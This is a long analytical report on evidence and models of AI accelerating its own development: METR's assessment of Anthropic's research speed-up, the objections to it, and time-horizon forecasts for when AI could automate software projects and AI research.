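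A software intelligence explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can take on more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, so there is less AI labour for each task.

Each condition compares a rate of improvement with the growth of research staff, which Tadepalli uses as the measure of research input. All rates are in natural logarithms per year, and each ratio must exceed 1:

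efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ staff growth = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = k · s · horizon growth ÷ ((1 − σ) · staff growth) = 3.45

The capability condition uses METR's doubling time. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The number k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Multiplying by s removes the growth that comes from compute. Here, σ measures how easily progress on one research task can replace progress on another.

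| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of the uncertainty it explains alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Share of horizon growth from algorithms (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
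| Doubling time of the horizon | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 0% |

Tadepalli drew values from these ranges 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence.

In this model, the doubling time explains almost none of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, because the capability condition is met by a wide margin. Even with METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the capability returns would be 2.3.

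That conclusion depends on using METR's tasks to represent AI research. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 of these tasks, but METR chose the task lengths to measure models, and real research may include more long tasks. At the bottom of the range for k, the capability returns fall to 1.4, which is still above the threshold. The sharp cutoff at the time horizon is also a simplification, since real agents fail at some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones.

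The model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli names as a major limitation. It also never reaches full automation, and it counts research taste beyond the human level only as greater efficiency. It therefore can't represent the taste-driven explosion in the AI Futures Model.

The most important assumption is how fast AI gets more efficient. Tadepalli combines four estimates, three of which lie between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), is only 1.09-fold. They traced a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations, and found that almost all of it came from changes whose benefit grows with training compute. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If the 1.09-fold estimate alone were right, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, and the loop would quickly die out with compute held fixed.

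## Evidence that progress has accelerated, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research was probably the main reason. METR published the assessment on 5 November after eleven weeks of access to the company's data. The estimate is very uncertain. The acceleration factor (the current rate of progress divided by the earlier one) ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the test scores are analysed. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up at about the same time.

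Progress seems to have accelerated twice, possibly for different reasons. The first acceleration came in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October. The second began around October 2025 and so far appears mainly in Anthropic's data. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the second acceleration is in addition to most of the first.

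### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, measures of progress in each stage of training, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and its spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, so the scores are Anthropic's own measurements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they never asked to try the models.

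METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, scored higher than any publicly released model. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These models have no release date, so METR could place them on the timeline by the day most of Anthropic's employees got access.

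The acceleration is much harder to see without the three unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Estimates of the speed-up have risen as newer models were added to the data. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's main analysis gives 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the last increase to the unreleased models.

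### The index behind the estimate

The 1.9 figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same statistical method as the original. The method summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a data set of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so points on the AECI and the ECI aren't directly comparable.

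To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen break and one after it:

acceleration factor = points per year after the break ÷ points per year before it

METR dates the break in the trend to October 2025. In Anthropic's figures from the spring of 2026, the earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year, so an acceleration by a factor of 1.9 would mean nearly 26 points a year.

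METR's 95% interval for the factor, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The analyst's choices, such as the date of the break, can matter more. When Mythos Preview came out, the same kind of calculation gave a factor of 1.86 or 4.28 depending on the break date, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the choice of scale. An hour of human time is the same length for every model, but the size of an index point depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. That assumption determines how far apart the strongest models are. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 129. The second year's gain is 1.9 times the first's. If the hardest tasks are really only half as far apart as assumed, the last model should score 119.5. The models'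 ranking stays the same, but the acceleration disappears.

When METR varied this assumption, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the scores about equally well. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), Rodriguez says almost every version of the analysis still showed progress at around twice the old pace. So 1.1 is an unusual result, but the scores don't rule it out.

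METR's conclusion is less precise than the interval for the index. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and its team did not fully agree. METR was also sceptical at first, because further progress tends to get harder and much of it depends on compute. It therefore expected that a marked acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input.

### Catching up, or one large model

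Anthropic's models could have started improving faster without the frontier of AI speeding up. If the best models across all companies gain 14 points in a year, and Anthropic starts that year six points behind and catches up by the end, its models gain 20 points, about 1.4 times the frontier's pace. METR accepts that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the speedup factor.

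*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. That drop would be expected if Anthropic had been catching up. METR offers another explanation, that rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would inflate their scores relative to Anthropic's and make 1.4 too low. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of the feedback loop appears above, used public data to check whether Anthropic was only catching up. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but, Rodriguez reports, came away convinced by it.

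Rodriguez considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. When Ord allows for such a jump in the fit, he gets a factor of about 1.4.

Anthropic's spring figures lead to a similar conclusion. They put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, about five months of progress at the old rate. If all 5.8 points were a one-off gain, the year's gain of 26 points would shrink to 20, or about 1.5 times the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower, was only about one point above the earlier trend. That fits the idea that Mythos Preview's extra gain came mostly from its size.

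Models 2, 3 and 4 are evidence against a purely one-off jump, after which later models should improve at the old pace from a higher starting point. METR found that the newer models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible, though they cover only a few months. The researcher Buck Shlegeris also replies that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion.

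The two corrections overlap because training a much larger model is one way to catch up, so applying both in full would overcorrect. With either one alone, Anthropic's progress is still about 40% faster than before, a substantial acceleration but well short of a doubling in pace.

### Tasks that are easy to check

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says one reason the factor may be too high is that the index focuses on checkable work. Companies can train a model on any task that a program can score, so scores on these tasks may rise faster than the model's ability to do the rest of a researcher's job. Forecasting AI Futures adds that Anthropic may optimize its models for its internal benchmarks, which make up most of the AECI. Outsiders can't check this because they have neither the benchmarks nor the unreleased models.

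The index can also miss progress. METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not sped up much, even though AI has recently solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test set with few very hard problems can't distinguish a model that solves every problem in it from one that could also do original research. One reason METR gives for why its factor may be too low is that the AECI has in some cases understated the growth of real-world impact.

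### Compute, spending and reinforcement learning

Apart from AI help, the most obvious possible explanation for the acceleration is that compute has grown faster than before. Anthropic has certainly been using more compute, but steady growth in compute produces a steady trend.

The formula for a partial speed-up shows how much faster. Suppose 46% of progress comes from algorithms and 54% from compute, and algorithms keep improving at the old rate. To raise total progress 1.9-fold, compute growth would have to speed up by a factor of

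(1.9 − 0.46) ÷ 0.54 = 2.7

on a logarithmic scale. A company that had been increasing its training compute fourfold a year would have had to increase it about 40-fold. METR saw Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each part of training, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

This rules out compute as the cause of a lasting change in pace more firmly than it rules out Ord's one-off jump, because an average over several models can hide one unusually large run. The effects of compute and algorithms may also be hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that better data might account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. If so, ordinary growth in compute could make a new method more effective, and some of the gain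 credited to algorithms would depend on compute.

Anthropic's progress may also have sped up because it spent more on staff and experiments. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In the standard model of innovation described above, a one-time increase in research input speeds up progress only temporarily. Hiring, new data or a breakthrough may well have started the acceleration, and METR thinks such causes played a large role in late 2025. But they are a poor explanation for an acceleration that continued into October 2026, unless spending also kept growing faster.

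Revenue gives a rough idea of what the companies could spend. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If a company's budget grows tenfold every year, that growth doesn't explain why its progress would speed up. However, revenue isn't the same as research spending, and METR's headcount data would be a better test.

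The acceleration of 2024 came when companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason with reinforcement learning show both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. It can't tell which change was responsible, because companies also let models do more computation per answer and write out their reasoning at the same time.

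*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, argues that this faster pace can't last. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget, so companies could increase it much faster than the budget itself. If it started at 1% of all training compute and grew 30-fold a year while the total grew threefold, its share would rise tenfold each year and reach 100% after two years. After that, it could grow no faster than the total. The post expected the growth of time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year back towards the threefold rate seen before 2024.

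There was no sign of this by November 2026, when METR's update still showed tenfold growth, though the forecast has another year to run. Even if the forecast is right about the pace since 2024, reinforcement learning would explain the second acceleration only if companies had begun to scale it up even faster around October 2025, and METR's compute figures also covered reinforcement learning.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

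METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and Anthropic's staff have no consensus on the share. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI supplies 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in the speed multiplier, and without AI's extra help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The public part of the case rests on timing, interviews and the weakness of other explanations. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. In the assessment, as cited by Brinsa, one researcher said that coding up an idea could once take two days, so some experiments never happened, and that people now try far more ideas. Employees mostly described AI as an assistant, but they also reported early signs of more independent contributions in several parts of model training.

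METR gives staff surveys very little weight, though they look like much stronger evidence. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees voted with emoji on how much more productive AI made them. In October, users of the most capable internal model reported an average of about 12 times, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

People answered these polls quickly, and few can picture how their year would have gone without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

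A more careful question might produce a lower number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be just as happy if all its technical staff lost AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was going about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI.

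Counts of lines of code can also overstate progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were adding eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Even if every researcher truly became 12 times as productive, the company's total progress would speed up by much less. The rules from the previous section give a rough estimate. If algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, a twelvefold gain in labour would make algorithmic progress 3.5 times as fast and total progress 2.1 times as fast. With the lower exponent of 0.25, total progress would be only 1.4 times as fast. A 1.6-fold gain in labour would make total progress at most 1.1 times as fast.

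The calculation also works in reverse. For a 1.9-fold rate of total progress, with compute growing as before and a share of s = 0.46 from algorithms, algorithmic progress must run

m = 1 + (1.9 − 1) ÷ 0.46 = 3.0

times as fast as before. The table repeats this for other acceleration factors and for Tadepalli's lowest and highest values of s.

| Acceleration factor | Algorithmic progress needed, s = 0.31 | s = 0.46 | s = 0.71 |
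|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's analyses) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.4 (all developers' models, or Ord's reading) | 2.3 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 (METR's main analysis) | 3.9 times | 3.0 times | 2.3 times |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's analyses) | 7.1 times | 5.1 times | 3.7 times |

If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it must have made algorithmic progress about 2.6 times as fast. Under the square-root rule, that requires nearly seven times as much research labour as the human staff provide alone, which is high but below what employees report. With an exponent of 0.25, it requires about 43 times as much, far above even the Slack poll results. METR's two central estimates are therefore consistent only if extra labour is quite effective, which would mean that a shortage of compute for experiments is not yet a serious constraint. METR looked for such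 a constraint and found none that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, but not what had been redacted.

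Readers can check the arithmetic on the index, which is the part most open to Ord's objection, but not most of the reasoning behind the 80%, the analysis of bottlenecks or METR's more detailed estimates of acceleration. METR says the hidden evidence made it take a twofold acceleration more seriously. It adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

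Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive. McCandlish also argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and adds that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

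METR chose its own methods and wrote its own conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic for its facts. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It also supplied the two researchers METR worked with most closely, who know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring acceleration. If Anthropic is mistaken in how it thinks about its own progress, METR could have repeated the mistake in its assessment without noticing.

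### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's own public estimate, in its August *Risk Report* (2026), had been lower. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the public version, AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The report used a threshold that Rodriguez describes as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time it reaches that threshold.

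Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version. Its central estimate was an acceleration factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and it thought the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

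Some of this disagreement comes from measuring two different things. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, while Benzinga's summary compares current progress with what it would be now without AI. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress without AI would have slowed, so AI would have to more than double that slower pace for progress to be twice as fast as before. But if hiring also sped up progress, AI's contribution could be less than a doubling even when progress is twice as fast as before.

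### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's account from October 2026 is the clearest contrary evidence from another leading company. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment. So a company can hand most of its coding to AI without any clear change in how fast its models improve.

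A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This could reflect a real change between October and late November, or only looser wording in an interview. The two statements can also both be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to help more every year just to keep the index rising at its old rate.

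OpenAI's figures, described above, show that agents do more and more for its researchers. That should speed up research, but the figures don't measure how fast the models improve. The researchers' accounts of GPT-6 Astra suggest that agents had mostly helped carry out people's ideas. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI sees strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic has sped up and Google DeepMind apparently has not. This might be because the companies differ, or because each uses its own index, built from its own choice of tests. METR has not done a comparable assessment at the other two companies, so it's too early to treat Anthropic's acceleration as typical of the field.

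### Algorithms and compute at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

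This supports METR's view that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It doesn't answer Ord's argument, because "most" models may not include Mythos Preview. It also suggests that 0.46 is too low for algorithms' share of progress at Anthropic. If the share were 0.71, algorithmic progress would need to be only 2.3 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The experiments that lead to better algorithms also need compute, even if the final training runs are fairly small.

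### From index points to time horizons

If the 1.9-fold acceleration applied fully to time horizons, TH1.1's doubling time would fall from 131 days to 69 days. Epoch AI's rule of five index points per doubling gives almost the same result, since 13.6 points a year means one doubling every 134 days, and 1.9 times that rate means one every 71 days.

The close match is partly luck. The rule applies to Epoch AI's index, and a point on Anthropic's index, the AECI, may be a different size. Even on Epoch AI's index, individual models' gains have differed greatly from what the rule predicts. The AECI also covers abilities other than long software tasks, so the growth of horizons could have accelerated by more or less than the growth of the index. And if the same improvement is worth more points near the top of the index's scale, the acceleration in points would overstate the acceleration in horizons.

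METR's November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days). The update covers public models from all developers and averages over a longer period, so it would not clearly show a recent doubling of the pace. If the doubling time had been 131 days for two years and then 69 days for a third, a 1.9-fold speedup, horizons would have doubled every 100 days on average over the three years. If the pace had risen only 1.4-fold in the third year, they would have doubled every 116 days on average. The reported figure falls between the two, so we can't yet tell from METR's public series whether the acceleration at Anthropic is closer to 1.4-fold or 1.9-fold.

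## Forecasts of when AI could automate software projects

If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the best AI models will complete half of month-long tasks like METR's by about July 2027, and half of year-long ones by about July 2028. If their horizons on real work are ten times shorter, both dates will be a year later. Several forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. That is sooner than the horizon trend alone suggests, because they expect AI to keep speeding up its own development.

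### Dates from the time horizon

The calculation starts from 40 hours (a working week), the figure Faisal reports for the best models in METR's November 2026 update. Naam cites a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Benjamin Todd based on Anthropic's capabilities index. Going from 40 hours to a working month (167 hours) takes 2.1 doublings, and going from 40 hours to a working year (2,000 hours) takes 5.6.

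The table uses three constant doubling times: seven months from METR's original paper, 4.3 months from TH1.1 for models since 2023, and 3.6 months from the November update. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The table sets the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, which was roughly the ratio for Claude Mythos Preview, and divides the 50% horizon by ten for real work.

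| Present horizon | Target | 7 months | 4.3 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, METR's tasks (40 hours) | Month | February 2028 | August 2027 | July 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50%, METR's tasks (40 hours) | Year | March 2030 | November 2028 | July 2028 | March 2028 |
| 80%, METR's tasks (10 hours) | Month | April 2029 | May 2028 | February 2028 | December 2027 |
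| 80%, METR's tasks (10 hours) | Year | May 2031 | August 2029 | March 2029 | July 2028 |
| 50%, real work (4 hours) | Month | January 2030 | October 2028 | July 2028 | March 2028 |
| 50%, real work (4 hours) | Year | February 2032 | February 2030 | July 2029 | September 2028 |

The exact starting point has little effect on the dates. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026, which Faster, Please! notes was a noisy measurement, changes the dates in the first two rows by less than three months at any of the constant doubling times.

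Whether the doubling time or the current time horizon affects the forecast date more depends on how far away the target is. For a target of one working year on METR's tasks, lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months adds 19 months, while a tenfold shorter horizon adds 12. For a target of one working month, the longer doubling time adds only seven months, while the shorter horizon still adds 12. The two effects are equal for a target about 3.5 doublings away, which is a little under three working months when starting from a 40-hour horizon. Forecasts for projects of a few weeks therefore depend mostly on how well benchmark results carry over to real work, while forecasts for projects of a year or more depend mostly on the doubling time.

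If AI must succeed 80% of the time on real work, two of the penalties apply and the present horizon falls to one hour. The horizon would then reach a working year in March 2030 at the fastest constant doubling time and in April 2033 at the slowest.

The factor of ten is a rough compromise. OpenAI's internal success rates imply a gap of about 18-fold at 50% success. Redwood Research, however, estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and saw no sign that this gap was growing rapidly.

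For some software, the adjustment raises the horizon instead. Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. It had expected a factor of about four. Twenty times 40 hours is 800 hours, or nearly five working months, so AI has probably already passed the first target for this kind of software.

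### What counts as automating a project

Marcus objects that METR's chart covers tasks that take a day or two, while a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. Forecasters have tried to define milestones closer to an engineer's job, but their definitions differ.

The *AI 2027* forecast used a "superhuman coder" as its milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI system that does an AI company's coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any researcher's area of expertise. The work includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

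The AI Futures Project now uses a milestone called "Automated Coder". Its April 2026 update defines this as the point at which an AI company, if forced to choose, would lay off all its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a company might still keep its engineers, because engineers and AI together could be better than either alone.

An OpenAI survey gives a rough idea of how far away that point is. It asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. For an Automated Coder, the headcount answer would have to include every software engineer. The comparison is loose because the survey covered research teams and a short period, but repeating the question every few months would track this milestone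 more directly than a time horizon does.

Two later milestones go beyond coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

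Automating a software project includes deciding what to build and maintaining the result, and none of these milestones matches that exactly. An Automated Coder could write all the code while people still chose the features and dealt with customers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could do the whole project. It is less clear whether a Superhuman AI Researcher could, since an AI with good judgment about experiments may not have good judgment about what users want.

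In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said they did not know which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the doubling time of uplift minus 1. If uplift rose from 1.5 to 2 in six months, this quantity would have doubled from 0.5 to 1. At the same pace, uplift would reach 3 six months later.

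### Whether long projects are made of short tasks

Cotra suggests that AI might not need a year-long horizon to complete a year-long project, because longer projects are easier to divide into smaller tasks. Short tasks such as debugging one failing test are hard to split up, and a simple browser game that takes a day is only a little easier. But a month of work on an online shop splits fairly naturally into parts such as the checkout and the inventory screens, and people nearly always divide projects that take years of labour.

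In the extreme version of this argument, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some would manage the project and divide up the work, others would do the tasks, and all would keep good records. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, 80 hours is three doublings from the table's 10 hours, and agents would reach it around October 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling.

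Cotra thinks dividing a project into separate tasks for agents probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that no task list captures. Dividing a six-month project well enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and can keep doing tedious work, so they can do far more documentation and tracking than human teams do, and the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of projects.

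One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. If a project would take one programmer 2,000 hours but a team could finish it in 250, it is three doublings shorter when measured by team time, and the 50% date in the table moves from July 2028 to September 2027. The date for a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture would move much less, because a team can't easily divide that work.

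### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts that extended the long-run trend have underestimated progress. METR's 2025 paper projected that AI would complete month-long expert tasks between 2027 and 2031, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. A seven-month doubling time, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon, implies a horizon of less than seven hours in November 2026 and one month in August 2029. The best models have already reached about 40 hours. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months from now on, they would reach a month in early 2028, near the start of METR's range.

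Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that AI seemed unlikely to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. The chance of this happening on METR's tasks is now close to even, since the table gives February 2028 if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months and December 2027 if it gets shorter. It still looks unlikely on real work.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record, partly because the curve on its published graph contained an error. When its creators graded its 2025 predictions in early 2026, they found that METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from their original model (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

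A commenter in tdo's thread had noticed the problem earlier. The graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model that year would be eight times better, and none was. Mythos Preview reached about four hours in April 2026. The published curve then rose further above actual results, and by Naam's account it showed that by November 2026 AI would complete tasks that take months.

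Results on the other measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo checked were mixed. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. Computing power grew mostly on pace, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. They estimated that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75% using data up to July 2026.

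One of the AI 2027 forecasters explains in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that the scenario was faster than their median forecast, though close to the dates most of them considered most likely. Results that lag behind the scenario therefore don't show that the forecasters were too optimistic by the same amount.

Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 are the easiest to score. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, and it had solved four of them reliably. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

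So far the January forecast has been more accurate than its replacement. The reported 40 hours is at the top of the January range, and another month at the current pace would raise it to only about 50. The comparison is imperfect because METR had to change its task suite to get the 40-hour figure. But the episode shows how easily one noisy result can make a forecaster overcorrect.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were further off. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated nearly 2 times at Anthropic. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

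### Forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic

METR's report led several people to bring their forecasts forward. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, since METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although overall progress had been slower than in the scenario. Everyone in the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

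They tried several methods.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation levels that Anthropic reports for its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
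| Tom Davidson's simplified model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The forecast dates agree closely, but the methods aren't independent. Several use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the largest single influence on their forecasts. If Toby Ord is right that Anthropic's progress has sped up only 1.4-fold, and AI caused 80% of that, AI's contribution is about 1.3-fold. The last method would then select slower simulations. That method already gives a later date when the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because the rise to 1.7 is then more gradual than in a typical simulation.

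In November, Cotra described a simpler extrapolation of the feedback loop, in which superintelligence arrives within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on the acceleration compounding, so it is better read as a scenario in which nothing interrupts the feedback than as a median forecast. In that scenario, AI would automate everything else soon after it automated software projects.

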